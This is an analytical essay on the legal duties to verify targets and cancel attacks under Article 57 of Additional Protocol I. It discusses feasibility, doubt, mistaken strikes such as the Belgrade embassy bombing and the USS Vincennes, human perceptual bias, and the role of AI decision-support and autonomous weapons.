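# Human and machine judgement in the duty to verify targets and cancel attacks

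## What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It allows them to attack enemy forces and the things those forces use, and forbids them to attack civilians and civilian objects. Attackers often cannot tell at first which they are looking at, so the law also regulates how they attack. They must do everything feasible to check beforehand that the target is lawful (verification), and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful (the cancellation duty). Both duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Soldiers, analysts and commanders used to do this checking alone, but they now share it with software that recommends targets and weapons that select targets themselves.

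An invented strike shows where the duties apply. At 14:05 a patrol reports rocket fire from an orchard outside a village. A drone operator turns a camera on the orchard and finds a flatbed lorry with a row of tubes under a tarpaulin. An analyst compares the picture with images of known rocket launchers and reports a probable match. At 14:20 the lorry drives off. The drone follows, loses it for forty seconds behind some barns, and picks up a lorry on the far side. At 14:31 a commander, with a legal adviser, watches the video, asks how far the nearest houses are from the road, chooses a small guided bomb over artillery and approves the attack. At 14:38 a pilot releases the bomb, which takes thirty seconds to fall. Ten seconds into the fall, the lorry has stopped and two people are pulling lengths of irrigation pipe from under the tarpaulin. The pilot can still steer the bomb into an empty field.

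The analyst had to verify what the object was, and the drone operator had to make sure that it was still the same object after the barns. The commander had to judge whether their reports were good enough to act on and what the bomb would do to the houses. The pilot could have held the bomb back and, after releasing it, had twenty seconds to divert it.

### Lawful targets and civilian harm

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

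The treaty defines a military objective as an object that passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the drafters could not simply list military objectives because almost any object can become one through the enemy's use of it. A rocket launcher passes the first test by its nature. A farm lorry passes it only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for something like carrying rockets, and an attacker cannot tell that from its shape alone. The treaty definition covers objects, but Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, applies the term to persons as well, which is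 convenient.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The ICRC stresses that the lawfulness of an attack depends on the attacker's evaluation beforehand, not on the results. Civilian deaths therefore do not prove a violation, and a bomb aimed at civilians is unlawful even if it misses them. An outsider judging a strike has to know what the attacker knew and planned, which the parties to a war have no obligation to publish.

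### Article 57, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Quéguiner argues from the text that this rule can create obligations by itself, although many readers take it for a preamble because its wording is so general. The later paragraphs apply to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas paragraph 1 applies to "military operations", which also include troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats. Since paragraph 1 covers more than the later paragraphs, it must have force of its own. It names no particular rank or role, so it binds the armed force as a whole, from the first movement onwards. A higher risk to civilians calls for more care, according to *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online legal handbook from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

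Under the duty of verification in paragraph 2(a)(i), an attacker must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection like that of a hospital, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis of the clause, divides verification into four components: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether an object of this kind is a military objective in these circumstances (the legal characterisation), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed (which Sari calls individuation).

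Much of Sari's argument depends on the last component. The clause refers to "the objectives to be attacked", so the duty applies to the specific person or thing being attacked. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives and still not know whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. An early identification can also go out of date. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals, which Sari cites, state that putting a person or object on an approved target list does not discharge the duty, and that the attacker must keep reassessing until the attack. In the invented strike, a correct identification at 14:10 would not have discharged the duty for the lorry that came out from behind the barns.

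Paragraph 2(a) is also unusual in saying that it binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Rules on the conduct of war normally address the state or armed group, which must organise its forces to comply, and Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, note that no other part of Article 57 singles out individuals in this way. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria took the phrase to mean the higher levels of command. State practice has mostly extended it to lower levels as well. Under the British manual, responsibility runs from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and the test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. Sassòli and Quintin prefer to ask who can in practice take precautions and knows the risks.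 As a rule of thumb for air and missile attacks, where the people at the end of the chain see little and have little time, they add that the less those people can verify, the more the planners must.

The other two duties in paragraph 2(a) bind the same planners and deciders. Under 2(a)(ii) they must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. "Means" are weapons, and "methods" include the hour, the place and the angle of approach. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river and not on houses. Legal writers disagree about whether the clause obliges an attacker to use the most precise weapon it owns. Most, Quéguiner reports, leave the choice to the attacker so long as the result is proportionate. Quéguiner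 takes the stricter view that no state has to buy precision weapons, but one that has them must use them where this is practically possible. Under 2(a)(iii) planners and deciders must refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to breach the rule of proportionality. They cannot judge this without first verifying the target, because they need to know what and where it is to estimate the harm around it or the advantage of destroying it.

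Paragraph 2(b), the cancellation duty, switches to the passive voice without specifying who must act. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner reads the clause as binding at every level, and above all on those who carry out the attack, because in modern war they are often not the people who planned it and may see things the planners could not. If an aircrew sent to destroy a supposed command centre finds a red cross on the roof, it must suspend the attack, report what it sees and request confirmation. Without confirmation it may not go on, even if it has orders to attack. On this reading, the pilot in the invented strike has a separate duty from the moment the pipes appear, even if the commander alone decided upon the attack. It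 is harder to determine how late in an attack the duty still applies and how obvious the mistake must be.

Paragraph 2(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". Like the cancellation clause, it does not specify who must act. It is the oldest rule in the article, and an earlier version appears in the Lieber Code, the instructions issued to the Union army in 1863. The exception is wide because attacks often depend on surprise. A warning about the lorry, for example, would have sent it away. Any warning must reach the people in danger in time and in terms they can act on. Sassòli and Quintin insist that an attacker who has given an effective warning must still take the other precautions, including for civilians who stay behind.

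Under paragraph 3, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. To cut a telephone network, for example, an attacker might have to hit remote transmission lines instead of the exchange in the city centre.

### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel, which both often fight from the air, are not. A state outside the treaty is still subject to customary international law, the general practice that states accept as legally binding. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, finds that the duties to take constant care and feasible precautions bind all parties in both wars between states and civil wars, and that no state made a reservation to Article 57(1). The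 study also lists verification as a separate customary rule.

The practice of the two absent states, the United States and Israel, largely supports this. In 1976, before the Protocol was adopted, a United States Air Force pamphlet reproduced the wording of the cancellation clause, and the United States has since recognised Article 57(1) as custom. Sassòli and Quintin find the US position inconsistent only on paragraph 3, which covers the choice between objectives. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense added to its *Law of War Manual* a section on feasible precautions to verify targets and a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information before the army treats a civilian as taking a direct part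 in hostilities.

*The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a 2011 review of American documents, found no single authoritative statement of which of the Protocol's provisions the United States accepts as law and which it follows only as policy. But that uncertainty does not amount to a claim that an attacker may skip verification or continue an attack once the target turns out to be civilian. The current disagreements are over how much checking is enough.

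### The targeting cycle, and where machines enter it

Armed forces divide the work of an attack into stages. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has two versions. Deliberate targeting deals with targets known in advance. Staff develop a file on each candidate, test the quality of the intelligence, validate the target as lawful, and place it on a list that the commander approves. Just before the attack, the unit carrying it out must positively identify the person or object as the one on the list. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for this, and compresses the work into a sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. (NATO's full version inserts "exploit" before the last step.)

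The lorry went through the dynamic sequence. The drone operator found it, the camera and the analyst fixed its position and supposed identity, and the drone tracked it. At the decision stage, called "target", the commander checked the rules of engagement, estimated the civilian harm and approved the strike. Engagement came with the bomb, and someone would assess the damage afterwards. Verification spans several of these stages. Finding and fixing supply the information, and the commander makes the legal judgement at the target stage. Tracking keeps the identification valid until impact, so losing sight of the lorry for forty seconds behind a barn can invalidate the identification.

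Machines now do some of this work in two arrangements. In one, a decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, and a person decides. The American Project Maven software detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. Such systems produce no physical effect themselves. They can assist at almost any stage, but most naturally in finding and fixing targets and preparing decisions.

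An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a preselected area and circles while it searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. People have already decided that such radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be. The weapon carries out the later stages of the targeting cycle, from finding a particular radar to destroying it. Because it applies force itself, it is legally a weapon and subject to all the rules that govern weapons.

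The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is less clear in use than on paper. States have been negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group, whose chair proposed in June 2026 to cover systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention. One objection in those talks is that a system would fall outside the definition even if its operator approved every proposal without looking. That risk seems real. Whether a decision-support system leaves the decision with a person depends on what the person does with the recommendation.

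### What the rules take for granted

Article 57 prescribes no procedure for verifying a target. The ICRC told the drafting conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that each force could work out the details for its own organisation and troops. But whoever carries out the duties needs certain abilities. The first is gathering information, which a commander mostly does through others. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, describes decision-makers as dependent on intelligence analysis when they classify a target, weigh proportionality and choose precautions. The second is recognising what the information shows, such as whether these tubes are a launcher. The third is doubt, which means treating a probable match as only probable and looking for evidence that would refute it, such as a farm that uses irrigation pipe. The fourth is noticing change,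 which is harder after a decision has been taken because someone must keep watching a target that everyone has already agreed on. The last is stopping the attack, for which whoever notices the change must have the means to halt it and be willing to use them against an order already given.

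## How much checking is feasible, and when a mistake is lawful

Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. It does not require all of these abilities in full, which nobody has. A strike that kills civilians can therefore be lawful if the attacker checked carefully, and a careless check can breach the duty even if the strike happens to hit the right target. Disputes about mistaken strikes are mostly about the checking done beforehand.

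### The drafting of "feasible"

The conference that adopted the Protocol discussed the word "feasible" at length but did not settle on one French equivalent. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, lists *pratique* and *utile* in other articles, while the French version of Article 57 uses words meaning "practically possible".

Britain declared on signing the Protocol that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC warned that if commanders could invoke military success alone, they would end up ignoring the humanitarian duties. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it changed the phrase to "humanitarian and military considerations". Of the ten states that made declarations about the word, only Algeria did not mention humanitarian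 and military considerations. Later treaties on incendiary weapons and landmines use the same definition.

Thirteen states also made declarations about how commanders decide. Under the British one, commanders have to rely on their assessment of the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. This rules out judging a strike by hindsight, but it gives less protection to a commander who never asked for information that was reasonably available.

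The United States prefers to speak of "practicable" precautions and to ask whether a commander's decision was reasonable. Its *Law of War Manual* requires "feasible precautions", while the Protocol requires "all feasible precautions", and two members of Congress complained in 2023 that omitting "all" lowers the standard. Sassòli and Quintin think that "feasible" is a stricter standard than "reasonable", and that most states have accepted the stricter one for attacks on land targets. For war at sea and in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", although the ICRC's commentary calls the difference between this and "all feasible precautions" tenuous.

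### What an attacker may take into account

The British military manual lists what a commander should consider: how important and urgent the target is, what intelligence there is about its use, which weapons are available, the terrain, weather and light, how close civilians are, and the risk to the commander's own troops. A. P. V. Rogers, a British military lawyer, adds the time available, the staff available to handle the information, and whether the information raises questions that need further research.

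How much checking the law requires depends partly on the attacker's equipment and time. Quéguiner finds no duty to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but a force must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. An air force with drones therefore has to check more than a militia with binoculars. When a target appears suddenly, the attacker may use a quicker procedure with criteria set in advance, so long as it still allows real precautions.

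Risk to the attacker's own forces is more contentious. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign NATO kept its aircraft high to protect the crews, and from that height pilots mistook a column of Kosovo Albanian refugees for a military convoy and bombed it. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that flying lower would have made the error less likely. Sassòli and Quintin accept that danger to aircrew can make a precaution unfeasible, but they adopt a limit from Rogers. Crews should not attack if they cannot get close enough to identify the target at acceptable risk, civilians are in real danger as a result, and no friendly forces are under immediate threat.

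What is feasible also changes with experience. A failed precaution does not make the past attack unlawful, but it may oblige the attacker to change its practice. After a cluster bomb malfunctioned over the Serbian city of Niš in May 1999, the White House restricted the use of such bombs. In Iraq in 2003, American forces kept using satellite phone coordinates to target Iraqi leaders, although the strikes missed the leaders and killed civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing these strikes was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Kosovo committee thought that a few failures among many successes do not prove a system inadequate. Quéguiner partly agrees, but insists that investigators still examine the individual incident and that the force correct whatever went wrong.

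### Weighing benefit against cost

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, offers commanders a rule for combining these factors. The humanitarian consideration is how many civilians a precaution would spare. The military consideration is the delay, demand on staff, danger to troops or loss of targets it would cause. Under this rule, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage.

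Few rules in the law of armed conflict let a party cite cost as a reason not to comply. A state cannot justify bombing a house it knows to be civilian by saying that sparing it would be too expensive. Wolf accepts cost as a reason to omit a precaution because the treaty requires everything feasible, not everything possible. An attack without the precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

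In an example adapted from Wolf, an extra check would halve the share of civilians among the people a force marks as targets. If 20 in every 100 are civilians, the check removes 20 civilians from the list for every 200 people marked. If one in 100 is a civilian, it removes one. The law might require the force to accept the delay caused by the check in the first case, but excuse it from doing so in the second. So a force needs some estimate of how often it is wrong before it can tell which precautions it may leave out.

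The weak point in weighing cost against benefit is that minutes of delay and dead farmers have no common unit. Wolf notes that this weighing is not the proportionality test and requires no particular balance, only that someone decide which side prevails. A commander who values speed highly will find few precautions feasible, which comes close to what worried the ICRC about Britain's original declaration.

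Other readings give cost less weight. "Feasible" can be taken to mean "practically possible", as in the French text, so that military considerations help determine whether a precaution can be taken in the fight at hand, without weighing its cost. Quéguiner comes close to this view, holding that a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. Sassòli and Quintin exclude financial cost when a force already has the better option, but they allow the force to save scarce precision weapons for the most important targets or those where the risk to civilians is greatest.

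The two approaches treat the lorry in the invented strike differently. The commander could have waited until it stopped and someone lifted the tarpaulin. Under Wolf's rule, whether the commander had to wait depends on how likely the lorry was to be civilian and how much harm another salvo of rockets would do. On the stricter reading, waiting was possible as long as the drone had fuel and nobody was under fire, so the commander had to wait. The two approaches will usually agree, because the disadvantage of making a check is often either trivial or prohibitive. They disagree about checks that are easy, slightly disadvantageous and unlikely to find an error, and routine targeting must involve many of those.

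Wolf's reading makes better sense of the states' insistence on military considerations, which would be odd to mention if the burden on the attacker did not matter. But the treaty says "do everything feasible", and "everything" is hard to reconcile with an even balance. The more natural result is that an attacker must take the precaution unless it has a serious military reason not to. On either reading, feasibility determines only how much checking the attacker must do, and an attacker who has done all of it may still be in doubt.

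### How sure the attacker must be

The Protocol has two rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is presumed not to be in military use. Taken literally, the rule for persons would prohibit an attack whenever even slight doubt remained.

States have not accepted that. France and Britain declared that the rule on persons covers only "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander's assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Gaudreau objects that this reverses the rule, since its purpose is to put civilians ahead of troop protection. Schmitt and Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), maintain that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, and that states have acted on this view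 since the principle of distinction was established. Quéguiner, by contrast, regards bombing on mere suspicion as a violation in itself, so the dispute is over cases where the attacker has more than suspicion but less than certainty.

The United States has changed its position on the presumption of civilian status. In the 2015 edition of its law of war manual, the Defense Department denied that customary law contains any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. Nasu and Watts (2023) recall in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* that it also argued enemy fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. Scholars and members of Congress criticized this position, and the department revised it in July 2023. Krass (2023), the department's general counsel, describes the presumption as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues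 Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, sets out the manual's revised text. To overcome the presumption, commanders must hold "an honest and genuine belief" that the person or object is a military objective, and may not rely on speculation. For example, being a man of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. But there is no fixed standard of proof, and commanders who act in good faith and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected.

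Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, calls this sensible. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, worries that any move towards courtroom standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" would shift responsibility from commanders to lawyers, and that such standards would be hard to apply under the stress of combat. Dunlap would prefer orders that specify which sources or sensors must confirm a target.

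Such orders belong to the rules of engagement, which a force issues to its own members and can make stricter than the law. The American rules for Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification" before firing and defined it as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. Marchant (2019) discusses positive identification under the heading "Rules other than Law" in *Know Your Enemy*, a thesis comparing American, British and German practice. A soldier who fires without it has disobeyed an order but has not necessarily broken the law of armed conflict. The definition does not set a numerical threshold either.

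There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold for certainty. A threshold of 90 per cent would allow up to ten wrong targets in every hundred. That looks far too lax for a planned strike on a house that analysts have watched for a week, and perhaps too strict for a patrol under fire from a window. The right figure would depend on the harm from attacking a wrong target and the harm from holding fire, so the American manual lists factors instead. Commanders also seldom have probabilities to compare with a threshold. They have an analyst's "probable match", and turning that phrase into a percentage adds no information unless someone has counted how often that analyst's probable matches are right.

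### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, but the intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

According to the American account, which China has never accepted, the error began at the CIA. An officer there had the target agency's street address but not its coordinates, and worked out its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, a technique meant for navigating on the ground. Reviewers then checked the result against databases of protected sites, which still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one and telephoned colleagues about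 it, but the strike went ahead.

The planners may well have been right that an arms procurement agency is a military objective, but they failed to confirm that the building at those coordinates was the agency. Wolf uses the case to argue that verification must cover a target's identity as well as its legal status, since otherwise "sloppy identification" could lawfully undo the most careful legal analysis. The committee that reviewed the Kosovo campaign took the same view of the duty. It said a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them.

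The repeated reviews gave little protection because the reviewers relied on databases with the same error. American officials had visited the new embassy, so the correct address was available within the US government, which makes it hard to argue that finding it was not feasible. The committee nevertheless recommended no criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face charges for relying on wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

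### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

Only mistakes of fact get much leniency. A mistake of fact is a false belief about the world, such as thinking that an embassy is the arms agency. Someone who knows the building is an embassy but thinks embassies are lawful targets is making a mistake of law.

According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible for a mistaken attack if its forces were negligent, but not if they took all feasible precautions. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes an individual's criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The crime of directing attacks against civilians requires intent, so a person who sincerely believed the victims were fighters seems to lack it, however unreasonable the belief. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia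 tribunal asked instead whether a reasonable person could have believed that the victim was a combatant.

Those who think an honest belief is enough to make a mistake lawful can point to the wording of the basic prohibition. Civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and it is odd to call someone the object of an attack meant for somebody else. Sassòli and Quintin admit that the words can be read as covering only deliberate attacks. They also accept, following the German lawyer Stefan Oeter, that although the standard for precautions is objective, the law can require only subjective certainty from the person who decides. The American definition of good faith as an honest and genuine belief also tends to support this view.

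A test of honesty alone favours attackers who do not look, because the less a pilot finds out, the easier it is to remain sincerely mistaken. Sassòli and Quintin answer this problem with the verification duty. They argue that attackers who do not do everything feasible to check what they are attacking have deliberately put themselves in a position where they cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The American manual also guards against the problem by requiring professional judgment and feasible precautions as well as honest belief.

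The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. An attacker who skipped a feasible check has breached the verification duty, whatever the attacker believed. The hard case is someone who took every precaution, had a clear picture of irrigation pipes, and sincerely but absurdly concluded that they were launch tubes. If honesty suffices, that person has broken no rule. Quéguiner would disagree, holding that those who decide on an attack are responsible for wrong decisions they reach through incompetence or negligence, even when the intelligence was reliable. That seems the better view, because the duty is to verify, and someone who grossly misreads good evidence has done that poorly.

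### Fatigue, overload and bias

Suppose the analyst who matched the lorry to a rocket launcher was in the eleventh hour of a shift, had already looked at four hundred vehicles that day, and had just heard about the rocket fire. A fresh analyst with no expectations might have seen pipes. Article 57 does not mention fatigue, overload or bias, and lawyers can use it to argue either that the mistake was lawful or that it was not.

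One argument is that such limits lower what is feasible, because the law should not demand more alertness than people are capable of. States define "feasible" by the circumstances at the time, which include an analyst's fatigue. Rogers also counts the staff and time available. In a commentary that Gaudreau quotes, Bothe, Partsch and Solf ask for "a reasonable and honest reaction" to the facts known at the time, which is a standard for a person under pressure rather than an ideal observer.

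The contrary argument is that Article 57 also addresses "those who plan" an attack, and planners act earlier, when more is feasible. A shorter shift or a second analyst may have been practicable for whoever wrote the roster that kept the analyst at the screen for eleven hours. Article 80 of the Protocol requires the parties to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations. The ICRC's commentary infers from Article 57 that the high command must instruct its personnel so that even those of low rank can act correctly. The Kosovo committee required an effective system for evaluating information, and a system that depends on people too exhausted to evaluate it is not effective. The rule about learning from experience also supports this argument, because if investigations keep finding that crews saw what they had been told to expect, the force has to change how it briefs them.

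These sources do not conclusively establish a duty to arrange the work around human limits, which has to be inferred from general words. The commentary is about instruction, not rosters, and the committee was only advising a prosecutor. The 2023 American manual refers to practices that mitigate the cognitive biases behind misidentification, but it does so under the heading of "heightened" identification requirements, which suggests that they are good practice above the legal minimum. Such a duty would also be a military burden, because rested analysts, like precision weapons, are scarce.

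Still, the inference is the stronger argument, mainly because it can accommodate the other one. The analyst in the eleventh hour may have done everything feasible for that analyst, while the officer who wrote the roster, knowing how eleven hours at a screen affects people, may not have. The argument from circumstances fails only when commanders rely on conditions they created and could have avoided. Even where nobody could have avoided them, Rogers's limit on high-altitude bombing applies by analogy. If the only available analyst is too tired to tell a launcher from a load of pipe, and nobody is in immediate danger, the fatigue is a reason to hold fire and does not make a weak identification sufficient.

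The same reasoning bears on staffing decisions. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon reduced its civilian-protection staff, gave up a database of records and built an AI assistant meant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the defence secretary acted against the advice of senior officers, and that a partial restoration was possible. Not all of that work was verification, and no treaty sets how many analysts a state must employ. But a government that dismissed these staff is badly placed to argue that the checks they used to make are not practically possible, even though that may be true on the night of a strike. The duty of constant care in paragraph 1 covers military operations more widely,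 and there is a case for applying it to the decisions that left the operation short-staffed.

How much checking a commander must do depends on what the commander knows, or could reasonably find out, about human error. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss warns that where decision-makers and lawyers do not understand the common biases of analysts, the steps that could reduce them "will go untaken". Under the states' declarations, such ignorance is an excuse only if the information was not reasonably available. A commander can hardly claim that about errors that the force's own investigations keep recording.

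## How people identify targets and where they go wrong

An analyst deciding whether a lorry is a rocket launcher can make two mistakes. Missing a real launcher leaves it free to fire again, and mistaking a farm lorry for a launcher may get the farmer killed. Given the same picture, the analyst can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

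Engineers worked out the mathematics of this trade-off for radar receivers, and in the 1950s psychologists applied it to people, calling it signal detection theory. The theory supposes that each vehicle gives the observer a weaker or stronger impression of being a launcher. Launchers give stronger impressions on average, but light, distance and tarpaulins vary, so some farm lorries give stronger impressions than some launchers. The observer reports a launcher whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold called the decision criterion. Correctly reporting a launcher is a hit, and reporting one when the vehicle is something else is a false alarm, or false positive.

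Suppose that the impressions from launchers form one bell curve and those from lorries form another of the same width, and that the two overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, d′. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. An analyst who labels 90 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of lorries as launchers has z values of 1.28 and −0.84. The difference between them, about 2.1, is the analyst's sensitivity.

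Now a commander who has lost soldiers to rockets tells the analyst not to miss any more. The analyst relaxes the criterion until the hit rate reaches 98 per cent, for which z is 2.05. The picture is no better, so the sensitivity is still 2.12 and z for false alarms must be −0.07, a rate of 47 per cent. The analyst finds eight more of every hundred launchers than before, but also wrongly reports 27 more of every hundred lorries as launchers.

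A sharper camera or a second angle would raise the sensitivity instead. At a d′ of 3, the analyst could keep the original hit rate of 90 per cent with a false-alarm rate of only about 4 per cent. In these terms, verification means raising sensitivity, while the legal rules on doubt concern where to set the criterion. Telling a crew to be more careful without giving it more to look at only moves the criterion.

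The figures are illustrative. To measure an analyst's real rates, a force would have to know what every vehicle was, including the ones it left alone, and in war it seldom finds out. Identification in practice also involves several people and evidence that arrives over hours. But the distinction between seeing badly and being too ready to call something a target helps explain what goes wrong.

### Expectation, stress and rare targets

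Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested it in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) with 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one indicating that executions deter murder and one that they do not. The experimenters switched the research methods between the two results so that neither result always had the better method. Students on both sides still rated the study that agreed with them as better, and most said the evidence had strengthened their original view. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this strengthening of views, but they have reproduced the biased rating of evidence more reliably.

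Context can mislead experts too. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, tested a tiny sample of five fingerprint examiners. The examiners were given pairs of prints that they had declared a match some years before, but this time a colleague told them that the prints came from a notorious false match by the FBI. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stuck to the original answer.

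Expectation can also affect what people think they have seen. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed 28 students playing cards for between 10 milliseconds and one second. Some were trick cards, such as a red six of spades. The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. Before they recognised a trick card, they often confidently reported an ordinary one without considering the odd colour. Even after a full second, they failed to recognise about one trick card in ten.

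Under stress, people attend to less. Gershon Weltman, Janice Smith and Glen Egstrom (1971), in *Perceptual Narrowing During Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure*, had volunteers do a visual task straight ahead while watching for a light at the edge of their view. Some sat in a pressure chamber and believed it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. This group did as well as the others on the central task but missed more of the lights. Stress may also lead people to act on less evidence. Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans, in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), put 36 police officers through a video exercise, with and without a device that could fire plastic pellets back at them. With the device on, the officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. Their eye movements were much the same, so they seem to have needed less evidence before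 firing.

How often targets appear also affects the mistakes people make. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This effect is separate from the loss of vigilance that comes with hours of monitoring. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that when almost every picture contained a target, people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. An analyst who has spent a week finding launchers is therefore more likely to mistake a load of pipes for one.

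These volunteers were not deciding whether to kill anyone, so the effects may be larger or smaller in war. Official inquiries into mistaken strikes describe similar errors, but investigators who know how a strike ended can find bias too easily.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The best evidence of what happened is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), because Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes.

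The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civil and military traffic. The ship's radar showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a recognised airway. Its transponder sent a type of code that both civil and military aircraft use. But the aircraft was 27 minutes late, was heading towards the ship, and did not answer radio warnings. An operator then briefly picked up a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner on the screen but left the receiver pointed at the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have sent the code.

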